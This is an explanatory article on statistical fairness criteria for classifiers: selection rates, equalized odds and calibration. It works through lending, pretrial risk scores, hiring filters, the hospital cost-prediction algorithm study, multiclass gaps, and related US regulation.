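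Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion does not have the force of law and that employers can still be liable. Private lawsuits and claims under state law also remain possible. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to the guidelines from federal personnel rules on July 31, 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The EEOC plans to rescind its own interpretation, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the official timetable projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, though other agencies could continue to apply the guidelines.

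### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers who use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test the tools each year and to publish a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups, for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so a tool cannot fail the audit as it can fail the four-fifths rule.

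For tools that produce a score, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. This measures independence at a single threshold, which may not be the one the employer uses. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, and 500 in each are above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 200 people, and 150 of them are from group A, the selection rates are 15% for A and 5% for B, a ratio of 0.33.

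### Checking base rates first

Selection rates are also a standard measure in the Netherlands. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends comparing them when an organization uses profiling to choose people for investigation. Auditors compared them for checks on students' eligibility for government grants. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, advise examining base rates before relying on such comparisons. They work at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, but the paper does not represent the ministry's views.

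Their example is an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants it expects to repay on time. A third of the 6,000 applicants with long careers would repay, as would a tenth of the 2,000 younger workers. Here are two ways the bank's classifier might behave, with precision calculated from their counts.

| | Experienced workers | Young workers |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal selection rates** | | |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
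| TPR | 70% | 70% |
| FPR | 10% | 26% |
| Precision | 78% | 23% |
| **Equal error rates** | | |
| Selection rate | 43% | 34% |
| TPR | 70% | 70% |
| FPR | 30% | 30% |
| Precision | 54% | 21% |

An auditor who saw only selection rates would approve the first classifier despite its large FPR gap, and would flag the second because its selection-rate ratio of 0.78 is just below the four-fifths threshold, even though its error rates are identical across groups. When base rates differ, only a classifier that does no better than chance can equalize both selection rates and error rates.

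This advice is hard to follow because measuring base rates requires true labels, and auditors often turn to selection rates because they have none. In fraud investigations, for instance, an agency learns the truth only about the people its classifier picked for investigation. Bargh and colleagues suggest looking for labels or at least estimating whether the base rates differ. An agency could do this by investigating a random sample from each group, though this would mean investigating some people it has no reason to suspect.

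## Separation, or equal error rates

An auditor with true labels can compare people who are alike in what the decision is supposed to depend on. A score satisfies separation if it is independent of group among people with the same true label, written R ⊥ A | Y. For a yes-or-no classifier, that means every group has the same TPR and the same FPR. The CV filter from the worked example meets both conditions. It passes a larger share of group A, but separation permits that because a larger share of group A is qualified. A perfect classifier also satisfies separation.

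*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this condition equalized odds and proposes a weaker one, equality of opportunity, which requires only equal TPR. If the positive label is repaying a loan, people who would repay must have the same chance of a loan in every group, but the rule places no constraint on loans to people who would default. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes equality of opportunity as equal FPR instead. In its main example the positive label is reoffending, so the people with a claim to release from jail are the negatives.

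### ROC curves

A score's TPR and FPR depend on the threshold. Lowering the threshold lets more people pass, which raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR at every threshold. It runs from the bottom left corner, where nobody passes, to the top right, where everybody does. The better the score, the closer the curve comes to the top left corner, where TPR is 100% and FPR is zero. Passing people at random gives a point on the diagonal.

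Suppose an employer's score sorts applicants into high, medium and low, and predicts better in group A than in group B.

| Who passes | FPR, group A | TPR, group A | FPR, group B | TPR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| High scores | 10% | 70% | 15% | 50% |
| High and medium scores | 30% | 90% | 40% | 80% |
| Everybody | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Group B's curve lies below group A's everywhere except at the two corners, so no choice of thresholds equalizes both rates unless the employer passes everybody or nobody. The employer can equalize them by randomizing some decisions in group A. Suppose it passes everyone in group A with a high score and a random third of the rest. Of the qualified, 70% have high scores, and a third of the other 30% adds 10 percentage points, so the TPR is 80%. Of the unqualified, 10% have high scores, and a third of the other 90%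 adds 30 percentage points, so the FPR is 40%. Group B has the same rates when the employer passes everyone with a high or medium score.

Randomizing can reach any point between a group's ROC curve and the diagonal, but generally none above the curve, because it only discards information. The exception is where the curve dips inward, since randomizing between two thresholds can reach the points on the straight line across the dip. The combinations of error rates available to both groups are therefore the ones under both curves, with any such dips filled in.

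Equality of opportunity is easier to achieve because the employer only needs the TPR to be the same in both groups. At a TPR of 80%, the FPR would be 20% in group A and 40% in group B. With a finely graded score, one threshold per group is enough, so nobody's result depends on chance.

### Adjusting a score after training

Hardt and colleagues turned this geometry into a method that works on any trained score:

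1. Collect data on people whose score, group and true label are known, and plot a ROC curve for each group.
2. Find the region that lies under every group's curve and above the diagonal. At each FPR, its upper edge is the lowest of the curves.
3. Assign a cost to each kind of error, and choose the point on that edge with the lowest expected cost. With base rate p in the whole population, the cost is (cost of a false positive) × (1 − p) × FPR + (cost of a false negative) × p × (1 − TPR).
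4. Find a rule for each group that produces this point. If the point is on the group's curve, one threshold will do. If it is below the curve, use two thresholds: people above both pass, people below both fail, and people in between pass with a fixed probability.
5. Apply the rules to new people, using only their score and group.

The developer doesn't need to retrain the model or see its features. If the model gives only a yes or no, the developer solves a small linear program to choose four probabilities of a final yes, one for each combination of group and original answer. Hardt and colleagues prove that if the original score is the true probability of a positive label given the features and group, no classifier that satisfies equalized odds has a lower expected loss than the best one derived from that score. They still recommend investing in better features and more data first.

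The method can give people with the same score different chances of passing, depending on their group. In the example above, an applicant with a medium score is certain to pass in group B but has a one-in-three chance in group A. An applicant with a low score has no chance in group B but a one-in-three chance in group A. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) criticizes the method because people in one group cannot get the random odds that the other group gets. The adjustment may also help neither group. If the employer had passed applicants with high and medium scores in both groups, group A would have had a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%. Equalized odds makes both rates worse in group A and changes nothing in group B, which is another case of levelling down.

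### Who gets a loan

Barocas and colleagues compare the criteria on credit scores from 2003, which the US Federal Reserve published in a study of lending. The data cover 174,047 people: 133,165 white, 18,274 Black, 14,702 Hispanic and 7,906 Asian. The positive label is good repayment, which roughly means never falling 90 days behind on any account, so a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults.

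Barocas and colleagues assume that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. If q is the probability of repayment, a loan is worth making when q is greater than 6 × (1 − q), which means q is above about 86%. The lender then maximizes profit under each rule. Barocas and colleagues rank the rules by profit but don't give the amounts, because the cost ratio is arbitrary. The percentages below come from the original analysis by Hardt and colleagues, who used a sample of 301,536 scores and a cost ratio of about 4.6.

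| Rule | Who gets loans | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | Black people who would repay get loans much less often than white or Asian people who would | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | People who would repay get loans equally often in every group | 92.8% |
| Separation | The same, and people who would default also get loans equally often | 80.2% |
| Independence | Every group gets loans equally often, but Black defaulters get them over three times as often as Asian defaulters | 69.8% |

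Separation costs the lender nearly three times as much as equality of opportunity. The score predicts best for white borrowers, and equality of opportunity lets the lender benefit from that. Under separation, the lender has to classify everyone as poorly as it classifies the group hardest to predict.

These numbers are better evidence of how the rules rank than of how much a bank would lose. The analysis only moves thresholds, and a bank might lose less by retraining the score with the criterion in mind. The label is also much broader than default on the loan in question. At a common cut-off for prime loans, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on a new loan was about 2%.

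### The argument from equal claims

The main argument for separation is that people with the same true label have the same claim, so their group should not affect their chance of an error. For example, two qualified applicants have an equal claim to an interview. Independence permits a company to choose carefully in one group and at random in another, but separation does not, because the second group would have a lower TPR.

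The argument is strongest when the label describes something already true. In face recognition, two photographs either show the same person or they don't, and Barocas and colleagues note that no difference in qualification could justify more errors for one group. Loans are different because repayment lies in the future. Two borrowers may both go on to repay, and so have the same label, even though one had a 95% chance of repaying and the other 55%. Few people would say that the bank owed them the same chance of a loan. Separation doesn't require that, since it compares only group averages, but those averages depend on the share of safe-looking borrowers in each group.

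One kind of error may also matter more than the other. Barocas and colleagues consider it worse to unjustly deny someone freedom or an opportunity than to be too lenient. This is a reason to equalize only the rate of wrongful denials, as equality of opportunity does, rather than both error rates.

### Accuracy

The most accurate predictor usually violates separation when base rates differ. Suppose half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, and some applicants have a certificate that is twice as common among the qualified as among the unqualified. In group A, the certificate raises the odds that an applicant is qualified from 1:1 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. In group B, it raises them from 1:4 to 1:2, or 33%. If this is all the employer knows, the most accurate rule passes certificate holders in group A and rejects them in group B, so both TPR and FPR are higher in group A. Equalizing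 the rates means passing some people who are probably unqualified or rejecting some who are probably qualified.

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that equalizing error rates can hurt every group. They use data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, from the dispute over the COMPAS risk score, and suppose that judges should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending. The least harmful way to equalize FPR is to lower the threshold to 17% for white defendants and raise it to 31% for Black defendants. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, but its discussion of the effects only makes sense in this order.) Some white defendants below the 25% standard are then detained, and some Black defendants above it go free. Since most victims of violent crime know their attacker, the harm from those releases falls largely on Black communities.

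A later version by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) extends the criticism to more fairness criteria. In their college admissions example, several of these criteria lead to a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than one the college could have admitted. They also cite a 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates in pretrial risk tools but never passed.

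Defenders of separation reply that overall accuracy doesn't reflect who bears the errors. In the certificate example, the accurate rule rejects qualified people in group B because so many others in their group are unqualified. Hardt and colleagues want to move this "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision maker, who can reduce it by building a better model. This argument is good for an employer, who mainly has to conduct some extra interviews, but weaker for pretrial detention, where defendants and victims bear most of the harm from a worse threshold.

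### Infra-marginality

Error rates can differ between groups even when a decision maker applies one standard to everyone. Suppose a bank knows each applicant's true probability of repaying and lends to anyone above 50%. Three groups have 1,000 applicants each.

| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants who get a loan | 500, each with a 90% chance of repaying | 500, each with a 60% chance | 200, each with a 90% chance |
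| Applicants who don't | 500, each with a 10% chance | 500, each with a 40% chance | 800, each with a 10% chance |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% | 26% |
| TPR | 90% | 60% | 69% |
| FPR | 10% | 40% | 3% |

In group A, for example, 450 of the approved applicants and 50 of the rejected ones would repay, so the TPR is 450/500, or 90%. Group B has the same base rate and selection rate, but its TPR is 30 points lower because its risks lie closer to the threshold.

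Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A double standard would show up at the margin, among people whose risk is close to the threshold, but error rates average over everyone. The same problem affects precision. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) gives the example of police who search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance, searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% of the time for Black drivers. The police apply the same standard to both groups, but the lower success rate looks like evidence that they search Black drivers on weaker grounds. Simoiu and colleagues also analyzed 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that the problem can give misleading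 results in practice.

Unequal error rates can still show where better data are needed. In group B, for example, more information might separate applicants into likely and unlikely repayers, as in group A. But group C has the same two types of applicant as group A in different proportions, and the bank already predicts each type equally well, so its different error rates don't show a need for better data.

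Corbett-Davies and Goel found something similar in Broward County, measuring predictive quality by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. This area was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, yet the FPR was much higher for Black defendants. When they deliberately blurred the Black defendants' scores, the FPRs became equal only when the area for Black defendants fell to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing. An auditor who finds a gap should therefore compare the ROC curves before blaming the data. Some uncertainty would also remain whatever data were collected. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a group with less secure jobs, whose members default because of layoffs that nobody could have predicted.

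A better reply is that unequal error rates show which group mistakes harm more, whatever the cause. Among people who would have repaid, four in ten in group B are denied a loan, compared with one in ten in group A. Barocas and colleagues suggest that if nothing can reduce a large disparity, the institution should reconsider whether to base the decision on predictions at all.

Even as a measure of burden, an FPR can mislead. Suppose 1,000 defendants in a group would not reoffend and judges detain 200 of them, for an FPR of 20%. Prosecutors then charge another 1,000 people from the group with minor drug offenses, and judges release them all because they are low-risk. If none of them reoffends, the FPR falls to 10%, although the same 200 people are in jail and 1,000 more face charges. Corbett-Davies and Goel use a case like this to argue that a lower FPR doesn't mean a group is better off.

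### The label as a stand-in for merit

Separation treats people with the same true label as having an equal claim, so any injustice in the label carries over. Suppose the biased managers from the previous section gave bad reviews to 100 of the 200 good workers in group B. A classifier that reproduces the reviews exactly has a measured TPR of 100% and FPR of 0% in every group, so it satisfies separation even though it rejects half of group B's good workers.

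Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe several ways this can happen. Credit records may omit informal loans, which immigrant communities have historically used more, and so understate how reliably people in those communities repay. Courts measure crime by arrests, and police may arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct. Even a perfect measure of crime would depend on what society chooses to criminalize.

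Barocas and colleagues reply that a bad label is a problem for any use of classifiers trained on past outcomes, and that if people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be right to stop using such a classifier. That is a reason not to deploy it, but it doesn't make separation a reliable test, since an auditor who trusts the reviews would still approve the classifier above. Sometimes a better label is available. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that developers of risk tools often predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to bias than arrests for minor offenses. A hospital can likewise predict patients' illness instead of their medical costs.

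Missing labels are harder to fix. A bank can calculate precision from the people it lends to. To calculate TPR, it would also have to know how many of the people it turned down would have repaid, and Mitchell and colleagues point out that it never sees this.

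## Sufficiency, or scores that mean the same in each group

A bank that cannot measure TPR can still check whether borrowers with the same score repaid equally often in every group. Sufficiency requires this equality at every score. A score satisfies it if the true label is independent of group among people with the same score, written Y ⊥ A | R. For a yes-or-no label, that means:

P(Y = 1 given R = r, A = a) = P(Y = 1 given R = r, A = b) for every score r and every pair of groups a and b.

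Once you know someone's score, learning their group doesn't help you predict their label.

### Calibration by group

A score can satisfy sufficiency without being a probability. Suppose a lender grades applicants gold, silver or bronze, and in both groups 90% of gold applicants repay, 70% of silver and 40% of bronze. The grades satisfy sufficiency even though they aren't numerical.

A score is calibrated if a fraction r of the people who receive score r are truly positive, and calibrated by group if this holds within every group. The first property doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose equal numbers of people from groups A and B receive a score of 0.7, and 80% of those in A repay their loans but only 60% of those in B do. The combined repayment rate is 70%, so the score is calibrated overall at 0.7 but not within either group. Even a score that is calibrated by group may not match each individual's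 probability of repaying. Half the people with a score of 0.7 might have a 95% chance of repaying and the other half a 45% chance.

Calibration by group implies sufficiency, since the fraction of positives at score r is r in every group. The converse is true after a change of labels. If the lender renames gold 0.9, silver 0.7 and bronze 0.4, its score is calibrated in both groups. Barocas and colleagues prove that this always works:

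1. For each score r, let ℓ(r) be the share of people with that score in group a who are truly positive. By sufficiency this share is the same in every group, so one function ℓ works for all of them.
2. Give everyone the new score ℓ(R), and take the members of any one group whose new score is q. They may have had several different old scores, but at each of those old scores a share q of the group's members are truly positive.
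3. The share of positives among all of them is a weighted average of numbers that all equal q, so it is q. The weights can differ between groups without affecting the result.

The lender needs past labels to work out ℓ, but can then apply it without knowing anyone's group. If the original score violates sufficiency, no single relabelling will work. A common fix is to apply Platt scaling to each group separately, fitting a regression that predicts the label from the score alone.

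Sufficiency and calibration are so close that some authors use one name for both. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines "calibration" with the formula for sufficiency, as do Corbett-Davies and Goel.

### Yes-or-no classifiers

A yes-or-no classifier has only two scores, so sufficiency requires two conditions. People who pass must be equally likely to be qualified in every group (equal precision, or predictive parity), and so must people who fail (equal negative predictive value). A classifier can therefore have a precision gap of zero and still violate sufficiency, as this CV filter shows.

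| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass, qualified | 400 | 160 |
| Pass, unqualified | 100 | 40 |
| Fail, qualified | 100 | 320 |
| Fail, unqualified | 400 | 480 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictive value | 80% | 60% |
| TPR | 80% | 33% |

In group B, 40% of the applicants the filter rejects are qualified, twice the share in group A. A recruiter who meets only the applicants who pass would notice nothing wrong.

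### After the threshold

A score can be calibrated by group and still give unequal precision once an employer applies a threshold. With a calibrated score, precision is the average score of the people who pass. Suppose everyone above 0.5 passes in both groups. In group A, half of those who pass score 0.6 and half score 0.9, so precision is 75%. In group B, three quarters score 0.6 and one quarter score 0.9, so precision is 67.5%. The gap appears only because a larger share of group A's successful applicants are far above the threshold, which is the problem of infra-marginality again.

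Closing such a gap can create a double standard. Suppose 400 people pass in group B, 300 with a score of 0.6 and 100 with 0.9. The employer can raise precision to 75% by rejecting 200 of the 300, while everyone in group A with a score of 0.6 still passes. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn about a related problem with risk tools that report only "low", "medium" or "high". A developer can set a lower cut-off for one group and still produce categories with equal reoffending rates. Judges who detain everyone in the "high" category would then jail some members of that group and release equally risky people from the other.

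The two properties can also occur together. Chouldechova found that the ten-point COMPAS score was roughly calibrated by race in Broward County and had roughly equal precision across races at cut-offs of 4 and above. An auditor who cares about precision has to check it at the cut-off in use.

### Why ordinary training comes close

Developers often get approximate sufficiency without trying. Suppose a model gives a score of 0.7 to some people in group A, of whom 80% repay, and to some in group B, of whom 60% repay. If the features reveal group membership, predicting 0.8 for the first set and 0.6 for the second would lower the average squared error for these people by 0.01, the square of the 0.1 gap between the score and each set's repayment rate. Training reduces error, so it tends to remove such gaps. The best possible score, the true probability of a positive label given the features, is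 calibrated for every group that the features identify.

Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, turned this into a bound. Their sufficiency gap is the average difference between the rate of positives at a person's score and the rate among members of that person's own group with the same score. The excess error is the model's average squared error minus that of an ideal predictor that knows both the features and the group. They prove that

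sufficiency gap ≤ 4 × √(excess error).

The guarantee is much weaker for small groups. For a single group that makes up a share s of the population, the bound is 2 × √(excess error / s). If the excess error is 0.0001, the overall gap is at most 4 percentage points, but the gap for a group that is 1% of the population could be as large as 20 percentage points.

The excess error is small when the model is flexible enough, has enough training data, and can roughly predict the group from the features. Census data usually meet these conditions. Barocas and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to classify people by income in California, Texas and Florida. They imposed no fairness constraint. On new data, the scores were close to the actual rates for white, Black and Asian people, and for men and women.

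Liu and colleagues got similar results with a simpler model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, using an older dataset of 48,842 people. Leaving race or gender out of the inputs made calibration only slightly worse. The groups' confidence intervals still overlapped at every tenth of the score range, though intervals can overlap despite real differences when a group is small. The sufficiency gap shrank with more training data, but the separation gap did not.

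The third condition fails when group matters to the outcome and can't be inferred from the features. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a woman is usually less likely to go on to commit a violent crime than a man with a similar criminal record. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have identical records, and 30% of the men and 10% of the women reoffend. A model that uses only the record gives everyone a score of 20%, which matches the overall rate but is 10 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women. More data would not help, because the inputs are the same for both sexes. Some jurisdictions, such as Wisconsin, use gender-specific tools for this reason.

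Removing a protected attribute from the inputs can thus break sufficiency. This is a current issue in medicine, where a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from tools that use race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). Whether the new scores are calibrated within each racial group depends partly on how well the remaining inputs capture the information that race provided.

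If training without a fairness constraint mostly achieves sufficiency, requiring it changes little. Liu and colleagues conclude that calibration is an appropriate standard of fairness only where we would expect unconstrained machine learning to be fair.

### The argument for equal meaning

The main argument for sufficiency is that a decision-maker should be able to read a score the same way for everyone. Suppose a risk score of 7 means a 60% chance of reoffending for men and a 40% chance for women. A judge who treats every 7 alike is too harsh on women, and correcting for the difference requires taking gender into account. Corbett-Davies and Goel add that without this property it is unclear how a score measures risk at all. Criminologists routinely check for it, and it has long been an accepted standard for educational and psychological tests. Sufficiency can hold for one attribute but not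 another. Chouldechova cites early findings that a risk tool for people under federal supervision was calibrated by race but not by gender.

*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) disputes that violating sufficiency is unfair in itself. It describes a hypothetical judge whose risk scores are not calibrated for men and women but have the same false positive and false negative rates for both. The average expected harm from the judge's decisions is then the same for both sexes, so the paper argues that using the scores need not be wrongful discrimination. The argument will persuade only readers who already think error rates are the right measure of harm.

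A more practical problem is that a score can mean the same thing in every group and still be an instrument of discrimination.

### Ignoring useful information

Suppose a lender requires at least a 70% chance of repayment. Two groups have 1,000 applicants each, and in both groups 400 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 600 have a 40% chance. Income and credit history show which applicants have the higher chance. The lender uses them to score group A but scores group B by neighborhood alone, which doesn't distinguish between the group's members.

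| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 400 people at 90%, 600 at 40% | 1,000 people at 60% |
| Would repay | 600 | 600 |
| Get a loan | 400 | 0 |
| TPR | 60% | 0% |

Group B's score of 60% is accurate, since 360 of the safer applicants and 240 of the riskier ones would repay. The scores are calibrated in both groups and the threshold is the same, yet group B gets no loans. *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness* (2019) describes an extreme version in which the lender's score perfectly predicts whether each applicant in group A will repay but is uninformative about applicants in group B.

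Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this strategy to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in certain neighborhoods. The strategy costs the lender money because it turns away 400 people who are very likely to repay. A lender that wants only profit would avoid it, but a careless developer who leaves out important predictors can produce the same result by accident.

When the decision is a punishment, the trick is instead to ignore information about the favored group. Suppose judges detain anyone with a risk of at least 25%, and half of white defendants have a 10% risk while the other half have a 30% risk. If the tool gives them all the average score of 20%, judges detain none of them. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes this method but found no evidence that any organization had used it on purpose.

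Checking calibration cannot reveal any of this. Comparing TPRs does reveal it in the lending example, but TPRs can also differ for innocent reasons. A more direct test is to ask which available data the developer left out, and whether adding them would separate safer applicants in group B from riskier ones.

### Calibrated to the wrong label

A score can also use plenty of information and still be calibrated to the wrong outcome. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile,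 and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million Americans a year.

The algorithm did not use race, and its label was the patient's total medical costs in the following year. Its scores were well calibrated for costs, which at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. The scores were not well calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

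The two results are compatible because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, discrimination, and distrust of the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' needs.

To measure the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which would not be available to an algorithm in advance. A second experiment, in which the researchers trained three models in the same way on different labels, is a better guide to what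 a new label could achieve.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients, with a modest loss in accuracy at predicting costs. Human review raised the share much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% there would have been if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

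The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Later work found that the choice of inputs matters too. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used a synthetic version of the hospital data to train two models to predict cost. One used all 150 inputs, and the other left out past costs and demographics. Selecting patients with the smaller model enrolled more high-need patients and more Black patients at every program size. Ignoring information caused the problem in the lending example, but it helped here because the extra inputs mainly improved the prediction of spending.

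The same thing can happen with arrests. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a more heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offenses. Provided neighborhood has little effect on behavior, they are also less likely to offend again. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model that predicts arrests and uses neighborhood as an input will wrongly rate them as the higher risk.

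The day after the hospital study was published, New York's financial and health departments told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sells the algorithm, to prove that the algorithm was not racially biased or stop using it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) banned discrimination through "patient care decision support tools" and gave health organizations until May 2025 to comply. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that changing priorities and a reorganization had left the department's enforcement plans unclear. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions in October 2025, though HHS (2026) says the rule's core protections remain in effect. Runquist (2026)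 argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* that health systems are still adopting AI faster than they are building the governance to detect inequity.

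## How performance gaps differ from the three statistical criteria

A performance gap is the difference in one rate between two groups. A statistical criterion is a condition on the joint distribution of group, true label and prediction, meaning how common each combination of the three is. With two groups and a yes-or-no classifier, there are eight combinations, one of which is a qualified applicant from group B whom the classifier rejects. A gap has a size and a direction, whereas a criterion only holds or fails. However, very different distributions can produce the same gap.

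### Two classes

For a yes-or-no classifier, each gap tests all or half of one criterion.

| Gap | Criterion | What else must be zero for the criterion to hold | Needs true labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Independence | Nothing | No |
| TPR | Separation | FPR gap | Yes |
| FPR | Separation | TPR gap | Yes |
| Precision | Sufficiency | Gap in negative predictive value | Yes |
| Negative predictive value | Sufficiency | Precision gap | Yes |

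When a classifier has only two possible predictions, zero gaps in TPR and FPR are equivalent to separation, because a single rate determines the distribution of predictions for each true label. By the same reasoning, zero gaps in precision and negative predictive value are equivalent to sufficiency.

The table excludes gaps in accuracy. In *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) treat equal accuracy as separate from all three criteria, because groups can have the same accuracy but different kinds of errors. For example, if a filter's only mistakes are wrongly rejecting 100 of 1,000 applicants in group A and wrongly passing 100 of 1,000 in group B, it is 90% accurate for both groups.

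### More than two classes

With many classes, separation requires that among people with true label j, the share whom the model labels k is the same in every group, for every j and k. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) defines multiclass equalized odds this way. For the 28 occupations in the biography dataset, separation between women and men requires 756 equalities. Each true occupation contributes 27, because its 28 shares sum to one and the last follows from the others. Equal TPRs in every occupation guarantee only 28 of the 756. With two classes, separation requires two equalities, and equal TPRs for both classes guarantee both.

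Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of female surgeons and 80% of male surgeons, but labels the remaining women nurses and the remaining men physicians. The TPR gap for surgeons is zero, yet separation fails, and a recruiter who relies on the labels will contact some female surgeons about nursing jobs. Putzel and Lee (2022), in *Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness*, use the example of predicting how soon someone will reoffend. If the answer is one year, predicting three years is a much worse mistake than predicting two, so the rate of each mistake should be equal across groups. They think equal TPRs may be enough when every outcome is good, as when a college decides which admitted students get a scholarship or a place in an honors program.

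In the surgeon example, the FPR gap for nurses could reveal the problem, but mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose a test set has 100 surgeons, 100 teachers, 100 nurses and 100 physicians of each gender. The model correctly classifies every nurse and physician, but only 80 of the 100 surgeons and 80 of the 100 teachers of each gender.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 20 misclassified surgeons | Labelled nurses | Labelled physicians |
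| 20 misclassified teachers | Labelled physicians | Labelled nurses |

For each gender, the model labels 120 people as nurses, 100 of them correctly, and the same is true for physicians. The gaps in selection rate, TPR, FPR and precision are therefore zero for every occupation. Separation still fails because the model labels female surgeons differently from male surgeons. Sufficiency also fails, because the women wrongly labeled as nurses are surgeons, while the men are teachers. The model also passes an intermediate test from Putzel and Lee, which requires equal TPRs and requires each label to account for the same share of errors in every group.

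The reverse can also happen, so that separation holds but an FPR gap remains. Suppose a model labels 20% of teachers and no surgeons as nurses, whatever their gender, and treats men and women in each occupation identically in all other respects. Among people who aren't nurses, 80% of the women are teachers and 20% are surgeons, while for men the shares are reversed. The FPR for nurses is 80% × 20% = 16% for women and 20% × 20% = 4% for men. In general, the FPR for class k in group a is

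the sum, over every other class j, of P(Ŷ = k given Y = j, A = a) × P(Y = j given Y ≠ k, A = a).

Separation makes the first factor equal across groups but doesn't constrain the second, which is the group's mix of occupations. With two classes, the second factor is always 1 because there is only one other class, so separation makes both the TPR and FPR gaps zero. With 28 occupations, it guarantees only that the TPR gaps are zero. Orgad and colleagues' statement that separation "encapsulates" the TPR and FPR gaps is therefore correct for two classes but not for 28.

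Sufficiency guarantees equal precision in every class, but the four-occupation example shows that the converse is false. Only independence remains equivalent to its gaps all being zero, because for any number of classes it holds exactly when every selection-rate gap is zero.

Evaluators often avoid these complications by turning a many-class problem into several yes-or-no problems, such as nurse against every other occupation. Grazioso and colleagues measured the effect on a model that predicted whether students would drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, with groups defined by gender and by whether the student was international. When they compared every kind of mistake, the largest separation gap between groups was 61 percentage points. When they reduced the same predictions to yes-or-no problems, the largest gap was 43, 45 or 40 points, depending on which outcome they compared with the rest.

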